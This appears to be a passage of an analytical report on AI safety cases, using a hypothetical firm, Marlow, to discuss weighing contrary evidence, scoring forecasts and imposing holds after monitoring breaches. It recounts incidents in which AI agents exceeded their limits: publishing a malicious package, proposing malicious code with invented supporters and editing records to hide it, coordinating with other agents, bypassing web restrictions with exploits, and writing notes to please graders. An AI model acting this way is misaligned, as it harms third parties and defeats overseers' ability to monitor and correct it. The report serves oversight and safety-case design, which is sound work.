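### Three powers

The cases suggest that a critic needs to see the raw evidence, reach whoever makes the decision, and have the right to reopen the conclusion.

| Critic | Saw raw evidence | Reached decision-makers | Could reopen the conclusion | Outcome |
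|---|---|---|---|---|
| V., 2023 | Yes | No | No | The assumption survived until the attack. |
| Israel's review unit, 2023 | Yes | It had a direct route. | No | The assumption survived until the attack. |
| John McCone, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Largely, as director of the CIA | New photographs overturned the estimate. |
| Team B, 1976 | Yes | Yes | In effect | The estimate became gloomier and less accurate. |
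| METR, November 2026 | Much of it | Yes | No | A public disagreement about the threshold |
| Mythos 5, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Anthropic published criticisms it had not fully addressed. |

Critics often needed more than access and a route to the top, though half a dozen cases are too few to prove a rule. McCone also had the standing to press for the flights that settled the question. Team B shows the risk of giving critics these powers, which increase their influence whether or not they are right.

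Someone who can reopen a conclusion should therefore not also be able to replace it. Marlow could let its critic or an outside reviewer require a reassessment of any assumption by naming a contrary finding that the safety case doesn't address. The owner would have to reply in writing within a week, and someone who did not write the case would decide whether to keep the assumption. If the critic still disagrees, the safety case should record both estimates of the chance that the assumption is false, so the people who approve the model can see the disagreement.

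## Methods for weighing contrary evidence, and how they fared in tests

When Marlow's critic names a contrary finding, the critic and the owner of the assumption have to decide how much it should change their minds. Intelligence agencies have taught their analysts methods for this, mostly without testing them. When researchers tested one of the best-known methods, it gave analysts little or no help. Scored numerical forecasts have a better record but are hard to apply to the rare catastrophes that safety cases are about.

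### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations. Only one of them should be able to be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the item is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
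4. Remove any evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the total closest to zero counts as the most likely.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings.
7. Report how likely each explanation is.
8. List future observations that would change the conclusion.

The table below applies this to Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that published a malicious package on the real internet during a test. The ratings are only illustrative.

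| Evidence | The test misled it | It was reckless | It had a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt wrongly said there was no internet access. | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh copies recognised that most of the evidence came from real systems. | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger signs that the target was real did not make it stop more often. | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| It also exceeded its limits in British tests that had no such fault. | −2 | 2 | 1 |
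| Investigators found no goal beyond the exercise. | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −5 | 0 | −2 |

Recklessness scores best, which is close to what Anthropic concluded. But suppose a reviewer points out that a model with a hidden goal would hide it, and changes the last −2 to 0. Recklessness and a hidden goal then tie, even though recklessness fits the evidence better, because the method ignores supporting evidence. The method also ignores how plausible each explanation was beforehand.

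Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, suspect that the rule about negative ratings comes from misapplying Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but few single findings could refute a claim like "this model is reckless".

Marlow could avoid both problems by using probabilities. Suppose its reviewers initially think recklessness is nine times as likely as a hidden goal. They judge that investigators would find no hidden goal 95 per cent of the time if the model was merely reckless, and 70 per cent of the time if it had a hidden goal. Finding no hidden goal would then raise the odds in favour of recklessness from 9:1 to about 12:1. The finding is weak evidence against a hidden goal, but recklessness remains much more likely.

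### How ACH performed

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested ACH on 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. (A journal republished the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.) Participants read 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The early items favoured two of the three explanations, and the later ones counted more heavily against those two. Half the participants, chosen at random, used ACH.

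Participants rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, but they gave more weight to evidence for whatever they already believed. Among those with no analytic experience, the correlation between confidence in an explanation and the rating of the next evidence for it was 0.77 without analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 0.19 with it. ACH made no significant difference among experienced analysts, who had less bias to correct. Each group had only five to seven people, so the large effect on beginners may not be reliable.

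Mandel and colleagues ran a larger test, using a problem with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The ACH group's estimates were wrong by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it.

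The analysts also wrote out their reasoning, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. Only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Three ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. Ignoring those sizes is like investigating an alert without asking how often such alerts are false. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, as did 8 of 24 untrained analysts. Most of the untrained analysts had drawn a table unprompted, which may have made the groups more alike.

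Other experiments were no more encouraging. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence from sources of varying reliability and found that ACH did not make their probabilities more consistent. They also report that Martha Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias from ACH. According to a reader's notes on Hypothes.is (2024), her sample was 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London.

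In Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), people using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) tended to count two facts that always occurred together as separate evidence. Readers of the Mythos 5 table could easily make the same error, because its second and third rows both come from experiments on the same incident.

The evidence of harm is weak, since the differences in accuracy were not significant. The tests also lasted only hours and used artificial problems, so they can't show what ACH would do for a team on a long investigation. But a company that adopts ACH should not expect better estimates.

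ACH did help users in the tribe experiment with one task, judging which facts were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Marlow could therefore use the table to choose its next experiment, and estimate probabilities separately. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends a similar approach to investigating cyberattacks, using the table to find evidence that could rule out an explanation. It supports this recommendation with an argument but does not test it.

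### The value of a written record

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method partly because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. Such a record would be useful in a safety case, where a reviewer may have to reconstruct a decision months later.

But the record is useful only if it reflects how people decided. Dhami and colleagues found that only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently, and that nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own analysis. Karvetski and Mandel add that the method never defines "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the explanation is true, and another that the explanation is likely given the evidence, so a reviewer who sees a 2 in the table can't tell which the analyst meant.

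A company can keep an equally good record without these ratings by writing down each explanation, the probability of each finding under it, and the reasons. A reviewer who disagrees with a number can then change it and recalculate the result.

### Checking assumptions and listing indicators

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken Iraq estimate, official reviewers pressed American intelligence agencies to correct biases in their analysts' thinking. Mandel and colleagues write that a 2004 law required the agencies to use structured analytic techniques and that Britain introduced similar reforms.

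One of these techniques is the key assumptions check. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 tells analysts to write down their current conclusion and every premise it depends on. They then ask why each premise must be true, what could undermine it, and whether it was once true but no longer is. The primer's example is the 2002 hunt for a sniper around Washington. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but the police eventually arrested two black men in a blue car.

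Another technique is to list indicators, the events analysts would expect to see if a particular danger were developing, and check the list regularly. Marlow's assumption register combines the two techniques.

There is little evidence on whether either technique works. Mandel and colleagues complain that agencies adopted most structured techniques because the techniques looked sensible and seemed better than nothing. An AI company could run its own test using old safety cases with assumptions it now knows were false. It would give these cases to reviewers who had not seen them and have a randomly chosen half of the reviewers use the check. If both halves found about the same number of false assumptions, the check would probably not be worth the time.

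### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students judged studies of capital punishment. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but this instruction made no difference. They told others to keep asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that supported their own side, and their views did not become more extreme.

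This is easy to apply to a safety case. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its research model had, in one run, stopped attacking a real target. Someone at the company could have asked how much that run would have counted against the model if it had kept attacking. If the answer was "not much", then the model's stopping should not have counted for much either.

Related experiments support writing down reasons against a belief. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people had more realistic confidence in their quiz answers after giving a reason they might be wrong, but not after giving a reason they might be right. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, people who named a suspect early while reading a mock police file became biased against that suspect. Asking them why they might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to name more suspects did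 not. If that result holds more widely, adding hypotheses to an ACH table may help less than arguing against the leading one.

Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently judged the actual outcome more inevitable than people who had to list two. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that there were no good alternatives. Marlow should therefore ask for two or three reasons.

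Most participants in these experiments were students with nothing at stake, so the effect may be smaller for an engineer defending a product launch, but the method takes only a few minutes.

### Forecasts with scores

None of the methods so far tells people afterwards how good their judgement was. A Brier score does, by measuring how far a numerical forecast was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

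```
Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²
```

Suppose someone at Marlow gives an 80 per cent chance that the monitors will catch a planted case of misbehaviour. If they catch it, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they miss it, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

A person who believes the chance is 70 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting 70 per cent. That score is 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 if they report either 50 or 90 per cent.

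The largest test of such forecasts began in 2011, when an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, held a tournament on world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to the course notes *Better forecasting*, it won so decisively in the first two years that IARPA dropped the other teams. Three of its methods would be useful to a company:

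- Training. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years. A score of 0.20 would fall to between 0.178 and 0.188.
- Teams. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that forecasters who worked in teams were 23 per cent more accurate than those who worked alone.
- Aggregation. The project averaged many forecasts, gave the best forecasters more weight, and then "extremised" the result by moving it closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

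Average forecasts are extremised because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, which makes the average too cautious. One formula replaces a probability *p* with *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which turns 70 per cent into 84 per cent and 5 per cent into 0.3 per cent. A company's safety staff mostly share the same evidence, so extremising their average would make a small risk look much smaller without good reason.

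Simple corrections also helped the analysts in the tribe experiment. The researchers adjusted each analyst's estimates for the four tribes equally so that they totalled 100 per cent. If an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, for example, they subtracted 5 points from each. This reduced the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging just three analysts' estimates gave most of the additional gain. Part of the gain from averaging is automatic, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random answers.

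### How accurate are real intelligence forecasts?

Intelligence analysts have forecast reasonably well when tested. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them well calibrated but underconfident, meaning that the analysts underestimated how often the events they called likely would happen.

American intelligence reports are harder to score because many contain phrases such as "we cannot rule out". In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked five experienced analysts what probability each report implied. They compared the answers with prices in an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on the same questions. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth than the analysts' answers.

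Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubted that this showed the market was better. The market's average Brier score was 0.188, and the reports scored 0.252 as the five readers interpreted them. But the readers' own forecasts scored 0.194 before they read the reports, almost as good as the market, and 0.150 afterward. So the reports may have contained useful information that readers had trouble turning into a number, or the readers may have confused the reports' judgments with their own. Anyone who tried to score Anthropic's "very low" would have the same difficulty.

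Anthropic surveyed employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey came close to collecting forecasts that could be scored, but its answer options were too coarse. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recommends scales with finer distinctions. The survey also needed an agreed test of whether the model could replace a researcher, so that someone could check the answers three months later.

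Numerical probabilities may not influence decision-makers. In 1975, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the intelligence officer Zvi Lanir tried presenting them to Israeli leaders. Their account, published by the CIA, describes them as "naively enthusiastic" at first. According to Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project* (2016), they told the foreign minister that a failure of peace talks would raise the chance of war with Syria by 10 percentage points, and he replied that the difference was small.

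### Forecasting the results of monitoring

Marlow could ask each assumption's owner and critic to forecast monitoring results every quarter. The questions need to be as precise as those of Stastny and Lehner, who turned a vague warning about "widespread fighting", for example, into a question about whether a conflict would kill at least 100 people within a week before a given date. Someone who made no forecast should judge the outcomes, because an owner who had predicted few unauthorised actions could make the forecast come true by dismissing flags.

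| Question for the next quarter | Owner's forecast | Critic's forecast | Outcome | Owner's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitors flag 10 or more unauthorised actions in 400,000 runs? | 5% | 30% | No | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Will fewer than 15 of 20 planted examples reach the owner? | 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Will a random sample of 200 discarded flags contain a real case? | 10% | 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.36 |
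| Average | | | | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The owner did better on the first question but much worse on the other two. Those two show that Marlow was missing real cases, so the low number of flags is less reassuring than it looks. If Marlow had asked only the first question, it would have rewarded the owner for trusting weak monitoring.

Three questions are too few to show who has better judgement. Someone who gives 80 per cent to events that happen 80 per cent of the time will average a Brier score of 0.16 in the long run, but has about a 10 per cent chance of averaging 0.44 or worse over three independent questions. Marlow would need dozens of questions before giving one person's opinion more weight.

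### Why nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe

Suppose the owner puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and the critic puts it at 1 in 1,000. In a year without a catastrophe, both get a Brier score of almost 0. Waiting longer hardly helps to show which estimate is better, because a century without a catastrophe is only about 1.1 times as likely on the owner's estimate as on the critic's.

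Even after a catastrophe, the owner would score 0.99998 and the critic 0.998, a small difference given that their estimates differed by a factor of 100. A logarithmic score, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened and drops the minus sign, would penalise the owner much more heavily, with 11.5 against the critic's 6.9. But this would show who had been right only after the catastrophe, when it was too late to prevent it.

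Marlow can still score forecasts of one part of the estimate, the chance that a sabotage attempt would get past the safeguards. It can stage attempts in a safe environment, ask people to forecast how many the monitors will miss, and score their answers. It can't do this for the agent's inclination to attempt sabotage. It can score forecasts of milder misbehaviour instead, but people who are good at predicting milder misbehaviour may be no better than anyone else at predicting sabotage.

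## Deciding what to do while the case is in doubt

Suppose Marlow's monitors flag 11 unauthorised actions in 400,000 runs. This breaches the limit of 10, which Marlow set so that chance alone would rarely breach it. Finding out whether the agent has become less reliable may take weeks. In the meantime Marlow has to decide how much the agent may do, and whether the burden of proof falls on those who say it is safe or those who say it is unsafe.

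### Six steps after a breach

1. Impose an interim hold, a restriction on the agent's use during the reassessment. It should start on suspicion. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests when it saw signs of internet access, a day before it identified any break-in.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the transcripts, prompts, permissions and monitor settings, and keep the exact version of the model so that staff can rerun it.
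3. Look for the same fault elsewhere, including in older logs and in other agents that use the model.
4. Reassess every claim that depends on the assumption, using the register to find them.
5. Choose an outcome. Marlow could keep the safety case, narrow it, add safeguards, return to an earlier version of the model or withdraw the agent.
6. Publish what changed and why, including what the safety case said before.

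The British AI Security Institute's July incident shows why the second step can't be delayed. The institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. A clean-up like this can destroy evidence if nobody has copied it first.

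The incident also shows why a hold should cover every copy of a model. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Stopping only the first agent would have left the others running. AISI stopped every run and later began auditing its past tests.

Returning to an earlier version is easiest while a model is still in training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was trying to please whoever graded it. The company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises before continuing.

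### Who has to prove what

Before release, the burden of proof is on the developer. After a breach, the company can keep that burden by restricting the system unless someone shows that it is safe, or it can keep the system running unless someone shows that it is unsafe. The American regulator in effect took the second approach when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

Whether the agent is restricted while the case is in doubt affects how quickly people investigate. Those who want to keep using it have little reason to hurry while it keeps running, but they want an answer soon if it is restricted. They may also press for a hasty answer, so someone else should decide when to lift the restriction.

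Restricting a system can also reduce safety. A coding agent may be installing security fixes, and the British government relies on AISI's tests to learn what new models can do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, about nine weeks later.

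Frequent holds can also cause alarm fatigue, where people stop taking alarms seriously because so many are false. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance at any check that the agent's rate of unauthorised actions has tripled, and otherwise the rate just meets the assumption. About one breach in six would be a false alarm with a limit of 10, compared with about seven in ten with a limit of 7. If seven in ten holds have been needless, people will probably expect the next one to be needless too. Israel's costly alert of May 1973 similarly made another alert harder to justify. There is little direct evidence of alarm fatigue at AI companies. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed valid flags as false positives, but they may have done so for reasons other than alarm fatigue.

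The commercial cost can be large. Anthropic's security drive in spring 2026 gives an idea of the scale, although it was not a response to a breach. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training or slowing releases, but neither was stopping.

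A company can compare these costs with the harm a hold might prevent. A hold is worth its cost if:

```
cost of the hold  <  reduction in the chance of harm × cost of the harm
```

Suppose sabotage would cost Marlow $100 million. Withdrawing the agent for two weeks would cost $500,000, so this is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of sabotage in that time by more than 1 in 200. A narrower hold that costs $20,000 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 1 in 5,000. Marlow can't estimate either reduction precisely, but much weaker evidence would justify the narrower hold.

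A developer has good reason to restrict a model while its safety case is in doubt if a restriction that leaves most uses intact would work. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Customers could still use the model for almost everything else.

### Real holds and what they changed

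In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude had been taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic found that Claude had, for example, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. The suspension was broader than the one in July, which covered only cybersecurity tests.

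Anthropic published these findings separately from its risk reports and judged the behaviour much less severe than the July break-ins. That judgement may be correct, but the findings are still relevant to the August report's claim about known misalignment. Anthropic should explain in its next regular report whether they change that claim.

AISI used to allow internet access by default because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access in a cyber test. Anthropic confirmed in October that access was no longer standard in these tests. AISI doesn't write safety cases for the models it tests, but its old judgement worked like an assumption in one, and AISI changed it openly.

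The institute also said it would end its hold only after tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of its test design were in place. AISI (2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same applies to an interim hold.

Anthropic ended its July hold in stages. It resumed cybersecurity tests after adding a monitor that could block actions, and asked outside testers to follow new rules on isolation and scope. Some high-risk training exercises stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. But at the end of August, Anthropic was still developing similar rules for partners who used Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. If the doubt was whether Mythos 5 would attack real systems, it applied to those partners' use of the model too.

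Companies have less often withdrawn a model for its behaviour once the public was using it. The clearest example is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their poor decisions. Some testers had felt that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable test results. It withdrew the update within days and later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

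Anthropic made a much larger withdrawal in June 2026, in response to a government order rather than its models' behaviour. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order required the company to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and it complied by shutting off both models for every customer. So a company that runs its own models can withdraw them completely if it has to.

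| Hold | Prompted by | Effect on the written safety case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery of users | Changed the criteria for releasing models; no published safety case covered flattery |
| Anthropic stops cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | Signs of internet access | Rating raised from "very low" to "low", with the arguments kept |
| AISI stops its riskiest cyber tests, July 2026 | Agents targeting real people | No safety case, but a reversed judgement about internet access |
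| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | Findings published outside the risk report |

These organisations changed their operations much faster than they revised their written arguments. Changing operations first is right in an emergency. But if they never revise the arguments, whoever decides to lift the restrictions will be relying on an outdated safety case.

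### Marlow's 11 unauthorised actions

Marlow chooses a narrow hold. The agent can keep writing code, but Marlow blocks its access to stored passwords and to systems outside its current project, and a person has to approve each change before it goes live. Technical controls enforce the first two restrictions even if the agent ignores instructions. The hold also covers any new version of the model and doesn't lapse if the investigation runs late.

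Before the breach, Marlow was 95 per cent confident in its assumption, or 19 to 1. It compares the highest rate the assumption allows, which would produce 4 flagged actions on average, with the tripled rate it used to set the limit, which would produce 12:

```
Likelihood ratio for 11 actions = (12/4)^11 × e^(−(12 − 4)) ≈ 59
New odds = 19 / 59 ≈ 0.32 to 1, or about 24% confidence
```

The answer depends on the alternative, so Marlow should choose it before seeing the count. If Marlow compared the assumption with a doubled rate, the ratio would be about 37 and its confidence in the assumption would be 34 per cent. With a fivefold rate, the ratio would be 5.5 and its confidence would be 78 per cent, because the 11 actions observed are well below the 20 it would then expect. All three confidence figures are below the 95 per cent that its safety case needs.

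Two claims depend on the assumption. The claim that sabotage is unlikely loses much of its support, but it isn't refuted, because using a forbidden password to finish a task is not sabotage. The claim that staff have time to investigate every alert still holds, because the records show they investigated all of them without a backlog. The overall claim that the agent is safe enough now relies more on monitoring, so Marlow also has to check how quickly monitoring detected each of the 11 actions.

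Suppose that 95 per cent confidence counts as proof under either burden. If Marlow keeps using the agent as before unless it is shown to be unsafe, Marlow must be 95 per cent confident that the assumption is false before it restricts the agent's access. It is only 76 per cent confident, so the agent keeps its full access under a safety case with an assumption that Marlow believes is probably false. Reaching 95 per cent would have taken 13 flagged actions.

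If Marlow's rule is to restrict the agent unless it is shown to be safe, the hold stays. If the investigation finds no innocent explanation, Marlow should withdraw the claim that sabotage is unlikely and keep the restrictions until it has better evidence. It would then write a narrower safety case for an agent without access to passwords or other projects, and publish the count, the old claim and the reason for the change.

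### If six have an innocent explanation

Suppose six of the 11 actions came from one team in one week. The monitors flagged the agent for using a forbidden password, but the team says that it had given the agent permission and that the monitors' list was out of date.

If this explanation is true, only five unauthorised actions remain. That count is about 12 times as likely if the assumption is true as if the rate has tripled, so Marlow's confidence in the assumption would rise to 99.6 per cent. Because accepting the explanation turns strong evidence against the assumption into fairly strong evidence for it, Marlow should check the explanation carefully.

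If Marlow thinks the explanation is 50 per cent likely to be right, it can average the two results:

```
0.5 × 99.6% + 0.5 × 24% ≈ 62%
```

| | Confidence in the assumption | Continue unless shown unsafe | Restrict unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 actions count | 24% | Full access | Keep the hold |
| Six may be false alarms | 62% | Full access | Keep the hold |
| Six are confirmed false alarms | 99.6% | Full access | Lift the hold |

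Marlow has to be about 94 per cent sure of the explanation to return to 95 per cent confidence in the assumption. The team's word isn't enough for that, so someone outside the team should look for written permission that predates the actions.

The out-of-date list could also have hidden unauthorised actions by including passwords the agent was no longer allowed to use. If it hid as many real cases as it produced false alarms, the true count is still 11. Marlow therefore has to correct the list and rerun the monitors on all 400,000 runs before it lifts the hold.

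An explanation based on what the agent believed should count for less. If the agent had no permission but wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, the six actions are still unauthorised. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

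### Signs of a nominal reassessment

A company can complete all six steps on paper without seriously reconsidering anything. Several signs suggest that this has happened:

- The conclusion is unchanged and only its wording has moved, for instance from "very unlikely" to "unlikely at present".
- Nobody has withdrawn or narrowed a claim, or recorded lower confidence in one.
- The company raised the limit after the breach.
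- The hold ended because a deadline passed or a new model arrived, and nobody decided that it was safe to lift it.
- The investigators stopped at the first innocent explanation.

An unchanged conclusion can be correct. If dated records confirm that six of Marlow's 11 actions were authorised, and the second run of the monitors finds nothing new, Marlow has no reason to withdraw a claim, but it should still publish the breach and the records that explain it.

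Raising the limit is harder to justify. If Marlow raised it from 10 to 12, the 11 actions would no longer be a breach, and the chance of detecting a tripled rate in future would fall from 76 to 54 per cent. Any new limit should apply only from the next check.

Anthropic's response to the July break-ins was mixed by these standards. In August, it raised its risk rating but withdrew none of its arguments. In September, it withdrew its first explanation of the incidents. It also added a pre-release test that recreates the conditions of the break-ins, including an exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic did reassess the incidents, but it has not yet applied that reassessment to the numbered claims in its risk report.

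Marlow can make a reassessment in name only harder by writing down on the first day that the six actions will count against the safety case unless records from before each action show that the agent had permission. If those records are missing, the team can't ask Marlow to accept its memory instead.
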